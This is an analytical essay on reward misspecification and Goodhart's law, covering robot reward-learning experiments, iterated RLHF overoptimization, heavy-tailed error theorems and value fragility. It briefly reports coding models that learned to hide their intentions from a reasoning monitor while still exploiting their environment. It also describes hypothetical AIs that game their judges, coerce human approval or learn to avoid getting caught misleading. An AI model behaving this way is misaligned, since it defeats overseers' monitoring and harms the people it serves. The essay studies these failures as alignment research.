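A reward model can predict judgments almost perfectly and still be a very poor objective. Tien, He and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Each task had a known true reward, which they used to generate 52,326 comparisons between recorded runs. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons, trained a robot to maximize it, and compared the result with a robot trained on the true reward.

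| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the robot brought the spoon towards the patient's mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded runs. In those runs, the spoon moved farther back as it got closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward moving the spoon back, so the trained robot moved it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. This robot averaged 277 on the learned reward and −27 on the true reward, while the robot that fed people properly averaged 124 and 129. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun very fast, because speed happened to correlate slightly with success in the recorded runs.

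Tien and colleagues found that a larger reward model did not reliably improve performance. Performance rose steadily with the model's size only in the feeding task with the full 52,326 comparisons. In the reaching task, it improved at first and then fell below the level of the smallest model. With just 780 comparisons, larger models tended to do worse.

They also measured the distance between each learned reward and the true one. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the states in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but it extrapolated worse to the states that the robot reached through optimization (0.707 against 0.598).

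These results seem to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding, but the experiments differ in several ways. The robot comparisons covered a narrower range of behavior than their number suggests. The 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs of 324 recorded runs, and the set of 780 comes from 40 runs. Gao and colleagues drew their pairs from the language model they were about to optimize, so their comparisons at least covered the starting point of the search. The main robot experiments did not penalize leaving familiar states. When Tien and colleagues added such a penalty, the robot exploited the combined reward and performed even worse.

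The reward models also began with different knowledge. Gao and colleagues started from language models that had already learned from large amounts of text, while the robots' reward models were small networks that had to build every concept from positions, angles and forces. When Tien and colleagues gave the network for the scratching task an extra input indicating whether a scratch had taken place, performance improved drastically. Without that input, neither more comparisons nor a larger network had solved the task, even though the network already received enough low-level information to detect a scratch. The length of the true reward's description therefore depends on whether it can use the concept of scratching or has to be written in terms of joint angles.

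A larger reward model probably helps when the judgments it was trained on cover the region the search will reach, or when the model already has the right concepts to extrapolate from. Otherwise, it has more ways to fit the data for the wrong reasons. No experiment has cleanly separated these two conditions, so it is hard to say which matters more.

Extra inputs can also hurt. In the reaching task, performance fell almost linearly as Tien and colleagues gave the reward model more irrelevant features. Missing inputs can be just as damaging. When they hid the food from the reward model in the feeding task, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded only 4% of the time. A learned reward can therefore omit an attribute just as a formula can. Learning worked best in a running task where the true reward was almost entirely forward speed. With 7,140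 comparisons or more, the learned reward roughly matched the true one, probably because there was little to learn.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons did little to predict these failures. In one set of experiments, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal test error are equally robust. That may hold for language models that stay close to their starting point, but the robot results are a good reason not to rely on it for models that move further away.

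### Systems that aim at their judge's score

Training made the robots' high-scoring behaviour more common, and some of that behaviour happened to be bad, but none of the robots was trying to fool its reward model. A system that understands how its judge works and aims for a high score is more worrying, and there is a general argument against building one.

Suppose a developer splits a system into a planner, which proposes plans, and a judge, which scores them, and fully succeeds in training the planner to maximize the score. If the judge is the learned feeding reward, the planner may correctly predict that a spoon behind the patient's head feeds nobody, but still choose that plan because it scores highest. Improving the judge changes which plan wins, but the planner's search still favors plans that the judge overrates, and there are so many possible plans that some overrated ones probably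 exist.

A system whose goal was for the patient to be fed would gain nothing from the judge's mistakes. It could still misjudge a plan, but it would not search for plans it was likely to misjudge, and if it were sensible it would try to avoid them.

The argument is about what a system wants after training, so it does not rule out using reward models during training. Rewarding a robot for feeding people might produce a robot that wants to feed people, one that wants reward, or one with no goals in any useful sense. Reward models are dangerous in this way only if training produces a system that pursues the score itself.

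Critics reply that directly held values can be wrong too. Training might produce a robot that wants the spoon as far back as possible, and this robot would move it past the patient's mouth even with no judge to fool. Strong optimization does damage in both cases. The critics add that if developers knew how to give a system the right values directly, they would also have solved most of the problem of building a good judge. Using a judge also spares developers from having to say in advance which values they care about.

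The reply is right that removing the judge does not remove the problem, but the two designs do not seem equally fragile. A single badly overrated plan is enough to ruin the result for a planner that searches every possible plan for the highest score. A system with roughly the right values doesn't need to evaluate every conceivable plan correctly, as long as it does not seek out the errors. The argument is much weaker for a system that picks the best of a handful of ordinary plans, as people usually do.

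Adding another judge to catch the exploits may only give the planner another check to evade. Wang and colleagues describe experiments that trained coding models against a monitor that read their written reasoning. The models could learn to leave their intentions out of that reasoning and keep exploiting the environment.

A short rule, such as a set of pass/fail tests, can be exploited, just as a reward model can. The only exception is an extremely restrictive judge, such as one that gives a point for a single, exactly described plan and nothing for any other. But people can use such a judge only if they already know what they want the system to do.

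### Overoptimization in recent training

Developers usually try to fix this by collecting new judgments on the optimized policy's outputs, retraining the reward model and repeating the process. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve predicts that if k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold score will be βd log k higher than with a single round. The second round adds 0.69βd, while the fourth adds only 0.29βd.

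Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the remedy over four rounds and found a similar pattern. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. After one round, the gold score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. But most methods improved little after the third round, and none eliminated overoptimization. The larger reward models did consistently better, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Keeping all the judgments from earlier rounds helped more than any other choice about how to combine old data and reward models.

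The damage was also hard to undo. When Wolf and colleagues kept training the same policy from round to round, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model had been trained on newer judgments. Restarting each round from the original policy was more reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. The experiments used small models and a synthetic judge, so the number of useful rounds may differ in larger systems.

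Training the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model, does not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues' survey reports that methods of this kind show the same decline at high divergence, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. The survey calls the decline a "structural guarantee" for any compressed objective. That claim is too strong, given Neth's examples of harmless proxies, but the decline does appear across many methods.

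More elaborate judges have not reliably fixed it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares language models that give a verdict immediately with models that reason first. The reasoning judges did better on fixed tests, but when policies were trained against the judges, the immediate ones produced the higher peak score in 7 of 8 matched comparisons, as measured by a separate learned judge. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. A judge's test accuracy was again a poor guide to how well it worked as a reward. Larger immediate judges produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, but making the reasoning judges larger had less consistent results.

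DeepSeek limited its use of learned rewards for this reason when it trained its R1 reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that lasted 1,700 steps. Fixed rules supplied the reward for mathematics, coding and logic. The team used reward models based on human-style preferences only in the last 400 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The paper adds that a model-assigned reward becomes easier to exploit as training continues, and that a reliable reward is hard to build for some tasks, including writing.

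Here the simple objective withstood more optimization than the complex one, the reverse of the summarization result. This is probably because a correct final answer is most of what people want from a solution to a mathematics problem, whereas shared wording is only a small part of what they want from a summary. Rules still have gaps because, as Wang and colleagues point out, checking only the final answer also rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

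DeepSeek still used a learned reward because it had no rule for measuring general helpfulness. The final round of training raised R1's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, from 62.1 to 87.6, while its mathematics and coding results mostly improved only slightly. A language model judges the AlpacaEval answers, so some of that gain could come from answers that such a model rates highly but that aren't more helpful.

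## Does the damage depend on complexity or on the kind of error?

A learned reward outlasted a formula in summarization, while fixed rules outlasted a learned reward in DeepSeek's training. The length of a specification therefore can't decide by itself when it fails. The kind of mistake it makes may matter more. Most of the theory on this question writes the proxy as the goal plus an error:

M = G + ξ

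Here G is an option's true value, M is its score on the proxy, and ξ (xi) is the difference between them. The equation has no term for the proxy's complexity, so a one-line formula and a large neural network that made the same errors would do the same damage under the same search.

### Normal errors

Suppose that G and ξ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, as in the simple case that Gao and colleagues worked through. The expected true value then rises linearly with the score, with slope Cov(G, M)/Var(M). Since ξ is independent of G, the covariance is Var(G), so the slope is the goal's share of the total variance, or one half if G and ξ have equal variance.

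Measured in standard deviations of G, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If an optimizer picks the best-scoring of a million options, the winning score is about 6.9 on average, because the largest of a million normal draws averages 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected true value is about 3.4, while selecting with a perfect measure would give 4.86. A proxy that is half noise therefore delivers 71% of the possible gain, which matches its correlation of 0.71 with the goal.

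More search keeps raising the expected true value of the best-scoring option, from 2.3 with a thousand options to 4.3 with a billion. Even if the error's standard deviation is three times the goal's, the best-scoring of a million options still has an expected true value of about 1.5.

The proxy gets worse at ranking options near the top. Its correlation with the goal falls from 0.71 to about 0.2 among the top millionth of scores. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this correlation eventually falls to zero, but extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case "benign" because the true value still rises without limit.

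Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the independence assumption. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, the slope becomes (a + c) / (a + b + 2c). With equal variances it is still one half, whatever the covariance. The slope is negative only if c is below −a, and then higher proxy scores predict worse outcomes from the start. So if the goal and the error are jointly normal, a proxy that helps at all will keep helping as optimization gets stronger. The expected value of the goal can rise and then fall only with some other kind of error.

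### Errors with heavier tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. In a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error might make it eight times rarer, however large the error already is. The normal distribution has a light tail, so errors quickly become almost impossible as their size increases.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With an exponentially distributed error that averages 0.1, the expected true value rises to 0.90 as the score threshold approaches 1 and stays there at all higher thresholds. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law.

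A power-law error behaves differently. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is (0.1/x)³ for any x above 0.1. The proxy's overall correlation with the goal is high, at 0.96. An option with true value g reaches a threshold m if its error is at least m − g, and the probability of that is proportional to 1/(m − g)³. Averaging the true values with these weights gives an expected true value of m/(2m − 1) for any threshold of 1.1 or more.

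| Minimum score | Share of options that reach it | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| none | all | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 20 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

To score at least 10, the best possible option needs an error of at least 9 and the worst needs an error of at least 10. Under this power law, an error of at least 9 is only 1.4 times as likely as one of at least 10, so a very high score is almost no evidence of a high true value. With the exponential error, the ratio would be about 22,000.

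El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form, though Majka and El-Mhamdi would call it weak, since they reserve "strong" for goals that fall to their minimum. Here the goal falls only to 0.5, the value of an option picked at random, so hard optimization loses the whole gain but does no worse than a random choice.

If the goal and the error both follow heavy-tailed power laws, the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the top scores depends on which tail is heavier. It becomes almost perfect if the goal's tail is heavier and turns negative if the error's tail is heavier.

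### Errors that depend on the true value

The error generally has to depend on the true value for optimization to produce a worse outcome than no optimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value, but have heavier tails for worse options. The highest scores then come mostly from very bad options, and the expected true value falls without limit as the score threshold rises.

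They also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them. The proxy used the same formula for user satisfaction as the goal, so it was equally complex, but one wrong number made it underestimate how strongly past content changes people's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, which is 98% less than the 56,539 achieved by the best version.

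Light-tailed errors can still be unsafe when the error depends on an option's true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Options with true values between -1 and 1 have a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the other options have no error. All the errors are light-tailed, yet a score (true value plus error) of 6 or more is over a million times more likely to come from an option in that middle range than from one whose true value is 6 or more. Even very strong selection for high scores therefore almost always picks options worth at most 1.

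An error with a lighter tail can even do more damage. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's cases, the error tends to be largest where the true value is smallest. The average true value is 1 without selection. Among options that score above 100, it is about 0.0001 with one power-law error and about 0.000001 with a lighter-tailed one. The damage therefore depends on which options have the large errors as well as on the weight of the tail.

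### Heavy tails in AI training

Kwa and colleagues prove that penalizing a policy for diverging from the original model can fail if the rewards of the original model's outputs have a heavy tail. If the policy gives a combined probability of 10/t to all outputs whose reward exceeds some huge number t, its average reward rises by about 10 or more. If the original model's chance of exceeding t was 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.02 nats at t = 10,000 and only 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. With an exponential tail, the same change produces a divergence of about 10 nats in both cases.

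At t = 1,000,000, the heavy-tailed policy behaves like the original model 99.999% of the time and otherwise produces something with an extremely high reward. Its average reward is much higher than the original model's, but its average true value may be no better. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the result is only as bad as not optimizing. The proof does not require the error to be independent of the true value, but it shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to produce a different kind of policy.

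Relaxing the penalty provably raises the expected true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

Two tests on open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters found no clear evidence of heavy-tailed rewards, though a stronger search might. In the first test, the larger model's rewards for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normal. The second test was a search for sequences of text with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. A learned objective with billions of parameters can therefore have light-tailed rewards, which suggests but does not prove that its errors are light-tailed too.

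If those errors were also independent of the true value, the decline Gao and colleagues measured should not happen. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make an answer worse. They add that the reward models in the earlier experiments may instead have had heavier tails.

Capping a reward removes its heavy tail, but causes a different error if the goal itself is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system. Profit is about as simple as an objective can be, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. If the designer caps the reward, the system gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

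*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is more pessimistic, and argues that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. A formal objective leaves many aspects of human preferences unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them, so the error's tail is unlikely to be thinner than the goal's. Nobody can locate the turning point in advance, because that would require a mathematical description of the true goal. The paper concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization.

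The argument about the turning point is the more convincing of the two. Maier and colleagues admit that the theorems they rely on cover only particular families of distributions. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed with equal variances, their tails are equally heavy, and optimization still helps. Being unable to rule out a heavy tail is a reason for caution, especially if the damage would be irreversible, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy.

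### Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

The tail theorems take the errors as given. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides their causes into four kinds, which often occur together.

**Regressional error** occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. The student with the top exam mark is probably good at the subject, but probably also had a good day. When errors are normal, the size of this effect depends on variances and covariance, so a proxy's complexity matters only if it changes the errors. More complex proxies often have smaller errors, but no theorem guarantees it. One critic, in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, doubts that Goodhart's original law was about this effect. The doubt seems fair, since a proxy with only this flaw is still worth optimizing.

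**Extremal errors** occur when selection pushes the world into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. People who sleep eight hours usually feel better than people who sleep five, but someone who slept for twenty would not feel better still. Simple and complex proxies both fail this way. A short formula does so in the omitted-attribute model, and a learned reward did so when the robot moved a spoon behind a patient's head. In those experiments, a larger network extrapolated worse, which links complexity directly to extremal errors, but this is a single comparison between small networks.

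In a causal error, the proxy accompanies the goal without producing it. In Gao and colleagues' example, informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a policy rewarded for length can pad its answers without improving them. Someone who writes a short formula at least chooses which correlate to reward, while a learned model can pick one up without anyone noticing. The robot experiments also support a link between complexity and this kind of error, since adding irrelevant inputs to the reward model steadily lowered performance on one task. The same may happen in large language models as they take in more features, but this is an inference, and their wider knowledge might instead help them tell causes from correlates.

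An adversarial error occurs when an agent with different aims deliberately breaks the relationship between a measure and its goal. For example, if a website ranks shops by their star ratings, a shopkeeper can buy fake reviews. A simple rule is easier to game because anyone can read it, while a complex judge probably has more loopholes, though they are harder to find. If both inferences are right, a weak adversary would probably do better against the simple rule, but a strong one might find the complex judge's loopholes anyway. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could.

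The essay *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes the regressional and extremal forms of Goodhart's law as mistakes of over-optimization, which developers should be able to avoid. Avoiding them would require knowing when to stop optimizing.

### A geometric rule for stopping

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the geometry of reinforcement learning. As in the proof that almost all proxies are hackable, they represent policies as points in a flat-faced solid and rewards as directions.

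Training on a proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only slide along it, so its path bends away from the proxy's direction. The path bends further at each new face, and at some point the true reward may start to fall. The risk of this therefore grows with more optimization and shrinks when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is smaller.

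In this explanation, the damage comes from limits on what is possible, much as it does when a robot runs out of spare resources and starts taking them from whatever its proxy omits. The explanation doesn't require random errors or heavy tails.

Suppose a designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy reward. A step at an angle φ from the proxy could be as far as φ + θ from the true reward, so it is sure to help only if φ + θ is below 90 degrees. The designer can't see the true reward but can measure how much proxy reward each step gains per unit of distance. This rate is cos φ times the maximum possible rate, so training should stop when it falls below sin θ times the maximum. That threshold is 50% of the maximum rate if θ is 30 degrees and 87% if θ is 60 degrees.

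Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on their 30,400 simulated cases, and it prevented every fall in true reward. But it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates θ.

The angle measures how differently two rewards rank policies, and it has no fixed relation to the length of either one's description. Karwowski and colleagues varied something close to simplicity by setting between 10% and 90% of the reward values to zero. But they did this to both the true rewards and the proxies, so the experiment can't show what happens when a simple proxy replaces a complex goal.

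### Underfitting and overfitting

Curve fitting may offer an account of how simple and complex objectives fail. A straight line through curved data underfits because it is too rigid to follow the pattern. A very flexible curve can overfit because it follows the noise as well. By analogy, a simple objective would underfit human values, and a complex learned one would overfit the judgments it was learned from.

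The analogy has some basis. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, in which accuracy on the training data is the proxy and accuracy on new data is the goal. Maier and colleagues use a standard division of a trained model's errors, which also fits the analogy. Approximation error arises because the model is too limited to represent the right answer, estimation error because the data are finite, and optimization error because training stops short of the best fit. In the textbook account, a larger model has less approximation error and more estimation error.

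But modern neural networks often don't follow the textbook pattern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that networks with far more parameters than they seem to need can fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well. So even in ordinary prediction, complexity is an unreliable sign of overfitting.

A bigger problem with the analogy is that statisticians usually judge a curve by its average error on new points of the same kind, whereas an optimizer selects the point where the curve is highest.

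Suppose the true value of using an amount x of something is 2x − x². The best amount is 1, which is worth 1, and larger amounts soon do harm. People have data only on amounts from 0 to 1. The best straight line through these data is x + 1/6. A more complex proxy, 2x − x² + 0.1x³, has a typical error about half as large on the same data. An optimizer that maximizes each proxy gets these results:

| Largest amount the optimizer can use | Amount chosen by the line | True value | Amount chosen by the cubic | True value |
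|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 1.23 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10 | −80 | 10 | −80 |

The complex proxy holds up under a wider search than the simple one, but then fails just as badly. Gao and colleagues similarly found a later peak with larger reward models.

Changing the sign of the last term gives the proxy 2x − x² − 0.1x³. It is as complex as the first cubic and its errors on the data are the same size, so a test of average error on familiar amounts would rate the two equally. But an optimizer using this proxy picks an amount of 0.88, worth 0.99, however far it can search. The harm depends on whether a proxy overrates or underrates options outside the data, which can't be determined from its length or its accuracy on familiar cases.

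### Why the remedies for overfitting may not carry over

Statisticians commonly reduce overfitting by stopping training early, using dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training) or using weight decay (which pulls the network's weights towards zero). Each tends to favour simpler fits. Maier and colleagues suggest similar measures for AI systems, namely stopping optimization early or limiting a model's capacity.

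In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that these remedies may not work on an AI's desires. He considers a hypothetical brain-like AI with two learning processes. One improves its picture of the world, and the other adjusts its desires to match a reward function more closely. If the second process runs for too long, it "over-sculpts" the desires, and the AI comes to want whatever the reward function mistakenly rewards. For example, an AI that gets reward from human approval might kidnap people's families to force them to approve.

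Over-sculpting doesn't require a complex objective, since an AI can also fit a one-line reward too closely. The obvious remedy is to stop adjusting the AI's desires at some point. In ordinary statistics, early stopping works because the true pattern is simple and a model learns it before the noise. Some researchers hope the same will be true of AI values, and that "what humans value" will be simpler to learn than the details of how people collected the training data.

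Byrnes doubts that the intended goal is always the simpler one. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading". Both require the AI to model what another person believes, so the first is not obviously simpler. He expects the AI to learn "don't get caught" first, because it is more closely connected to whether the other person gets annoyed, which is immediate. The AI would then have the wrong desire from the first update, and stopping training early would preserve it.

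No experiment supports this prediction about which desire comes first, and it concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built. The example still shows that early stopping needs an assumption about what an AI learns first. Karwowski and colleagues' rule avoids that assumption but needs a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgments, but this would be hard for something as broad as human values.

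Byrnes is more interested in stopping some updates while allowing others. He thinks human compassion works partly like this. People learn what hurts someone while that person is present, but they don't unlearn it when the person is absent, even though harming an absent person often brings no penalty.

Stopping the updates causes its own problems, which Byrnes calls the perils of "under-sculpting". An AI's final desires may depend on the order in which it learned things, or even on chance. This makes the AI harder to predict than one that maximizes its reward, since people can at least read a reward function and ask which strategies would score highest.

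Byrnes is more worried about how a desire extends to new situations. Suppose designers find the concept "human flourishing" inside an AI, make it strongly desirable and then freeze it. The AI must still decide whether some unprecedented technology counts as flourishing. A person would decide by imagining the result and noticing how they felt about it, but the AI has no human reactions to consult. He expects blatant mistakes, though he admits he has no crisp argument for this.

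One reader replied to Byrnes that models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions learned from human writing and later training. Byrnes had anticipated a similar point in a footnote, saying that such cases aren't truly new to a language model because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. If he is right, good moral answers about imagined futures are weak evidence about how the same concepts would extend to a future nobody has written about.

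## How much is lost when a specification is almost right?

Suppose an AI's fixed concept of "human flourishing" is nearly perfect but leaves out the fact that people get bored. The mistake might waste somebody's afternoon if the AI only plans holidays, but an AI that rearranges the whole world to maximize flourishing might find the best experience a person can have and repeat it forever.

### The claim that value is fragile

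One of Yudkowsky's examples in *Value is Fragile* (2009) is a future of endless repetition. In another, an AI's values omit consciousness, so it fills the future with activity that nobody experiences. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* recounts his general claim that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it reliably inherits human values.

The usual argument that an almost-right specification would still lose most of what people value is that a good future needs matter and energy, and an AI with most other goals would use them in ways that don't benefit people. This is fairly convincing for goals unrelated to human values, such as making paperclips. It is weaker for goals that nearly match human values, since an AI with those goals would build many of the things people want.

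In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) states a sharper version of the claim, that if two value systems differ even slightly, a future optimized intensely for one will be worth little by the standards of the other. He distinguishes this from whether agents with slightly different psychologies would reach the same values after enough reflection. If they would, an AI might correct a small initial error by itself, even if the claim about extreme optimization is true.

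Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that the arguments for this claim also imply serious divergence between two people with slightly different psychologies, or between one person's younger and older selves. Either the arguments are too strong, or people should worry more about handing the future to one another. The divergence may still be worse with AIs, because they differ from humans much more than humans differ from one another.

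How much is lost depends on what counts as a slight difference. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a correct specification, which changes about one bit and produces the worst possible outcome. But small changes usually have small effects. If the best room temperature is 20 degrees and the loss is the square of the distance from it, aiming for 20.1 degrees gives a loss of only 0.01, while aiming for 25 gives a loss of 25.

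### Averages and products

The loss also depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a good future has ten components, each scored from 0 to 1, and its overall value is either the average or the product of those scores.

| What the future contains | Value as an average | Value as a product |
|---|---|---|
| All ten components at 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All ten components at 90% | 0.90 | 0.35 |
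| One component at 50%, nine perfect | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| One component at zero, nine perfect | 0.90 | 0 |

A missing component removes only its own share of value if value is an average of its components, but removes all of it if value is their product. Small shortfalls also compound in a product. With a hundred components at 99% each, the average is 0.99 but the product is 0.37. So if value is a product, the more components it has, the more accurate each one must be to preserve the same total.

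These scores measure how much of each component the future contains, not how accurately the specification describes that component. A small error in the description can leave a component with a score of zero, as the theorem about omitted attributes showed.

Human values probably contain both kinds of component. Consciousness seems to be like a factor in a product, since a future with art, knowledge and friendship-like behaviour but no experience would arguably be worth nothing. Music seems more like a term in an average, because a world without it would be poorer but still worth having. If so, whether an almost-right specification leads to disaster depends on which component it gets wrong.

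People could make the same kind of mistake without AI. Carlsmith cites the philosopher William MacAskill's 2025 series *Better Futures*, which examines similar concerns about human moral mistakes and includes *No Easy Eutopia*, written with Fin Moorhouse. On the product model, a civilization with one serious moral blind spot could lose most of the value available to it even if it got everything else right.

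Yudkowsky no longer thinks that a single missing component is the most likely failure. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is not good enough to get that close. He expects an AI to get some parts of human values roughly right on its training data, but he expects the outcomes that score highest outside that data to be far from what anyone hoped for.

### Agreement almost everywhere

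An almost-right specification guarantees a small loss if its score for every possible outcome is close to the outcome's true value. The loss is then at most twice the largest error, however hard the AI optimizes. For example, suppose every score is within 0.05 of the true value, and the best outcome is worth 0.9. That outcome scores at least 0.85, so the outcome the AI picks must also score at least 0.85, and must therefore be worth at least 0.80.

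*When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?* acknowledges that a condition of this kind, which must hold in every case, rules out the most severe failures, but argues that nobody could feasibly enforce it. A change in how the AI values one small region can break the guarantee, and testers can't examine every region.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied weaker conditions in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine researchers who can ensure only that an AI's values resemble human values in some measurable way before deploying it. They call the AI's values catastrophic if true value falls to its lowest possible level as optimization becomes unlimited, whichever optimization method the AI uses.

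In their railway example, an AI controls two switches at a junction that two trains are approaching:

| Outcome | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three outcomes out of four, but it prefers the crash. Each added switch doubles the number of outcomes. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 outcomes, so an AI could agree with people about more than 99.9999% of them and still choose the worst one.

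The result is less bleak if people regard many outcomes as perfect. For an AI to be catastrophic, it must then be wrong about every perfect outcome and at least one terrible one, because otherwise some method of optimization might settle on a perfect outcome. If 99 of 1,000 outcomes are perfect, the AI has to be wrong about at least 100, or 10%. This version of the theorem requires people to assign at least three different values to outcomes.

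Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy always exists in a continuous world. For any error tolerance and any limit on how often the AI may exceed it, they can add a spike to the AI's values at the worst possible outcome. The spike is so thin that random tests almost never land on it, but a strong enough optimizer will find it.

The proof shows that such values exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues admit that their construction isn't very natural. They considered assuming that training favours simple value functions, but the probability of a catastrophe can then still be arbitrarily large or small, depending on the language used to measure simplicity. The spike may not be complicated, because a system that already represents human values needs very little extra information to represent "human values, except that the worst outcome gets the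 top score".

A milder optimizer would mostly miss the spike. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which pick at random from, say, the best 1% of options instead of always taking the top one. This makes any option at most 100 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random pick from all the options. If the spike covers one option in a million, a quantilizer picks it at most once in 10,000 choices on average, while a perfect maximizer picks it every time.

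### The right attributes at the wrong exchange rates

Cross and colleagues also considered an AI that cares about everything people care about, but trades one thing against another at different rates than they do. Neth had suggested studying such proxies because the earlier theorem covered only proxies that leave something out.

The loss depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where getting more of one attribute means accepting less of another. If the possible outcomes are bounded, then for every point on the frontier, some proxy that values every attribute ranks that point highest. The worst such proxy therefore does as badly as the frontier's worst point. For example, suppose an AI runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With some exchange rates between the two, it serves as many meals as it can and satisfaction falls to zero.

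The size of the loss depends on the kind of error. In the earlier case, attributes a and b share ten units and true utility is ln a + ln b. The best split is five each, with a true utility of 3.22. Maximizing a proxy that puts 60% of the weight on a but keeps the logarithms, 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b, gives six units of a and four of b, for a true utility of 3.18. Maximizing a proxy with the same weights but no logarithms, 0.6a + 0.4b, puts as much as possible into a. If b cannot fall below 0.01, true utility drops to −2.30.

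The two proxies have equally wrong weights, but the first loses almost nothing because it keeps the diminishing returns, while the second loses a great deal because it assigns every unit the same value. Getting the general shape of human values right may therefore matter more than getting the weights exactly right.

### Whether learned values can be close enough

The researcher Katja Grace doubts that all value would be lost if a description of it were at all inaccurate. Nobody could write a complete set of rules for a realistic human face, but AI systems have learned to produce faces that look right. A learned model of human values might likewise be close enough.

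One reply is that "close" has no fixed meaning here. Two descriptions of value may be close in human concepts but far apart in an AI's internal representation, or the reverse, so an error that is small in the AI's representation might look enormous to people.

Another reply is that people often debate whether value is fragile without saying what they are changing. Fragility depends on which part of a system is slightly wrong and on what the system then does. Changing the utility function of a perfect maximizer differs from changing the training of a system that is still learning what people value. With the same flawed values, a quantilizer or an AI that people can still correct could produce a much better outcome than a maximizer.

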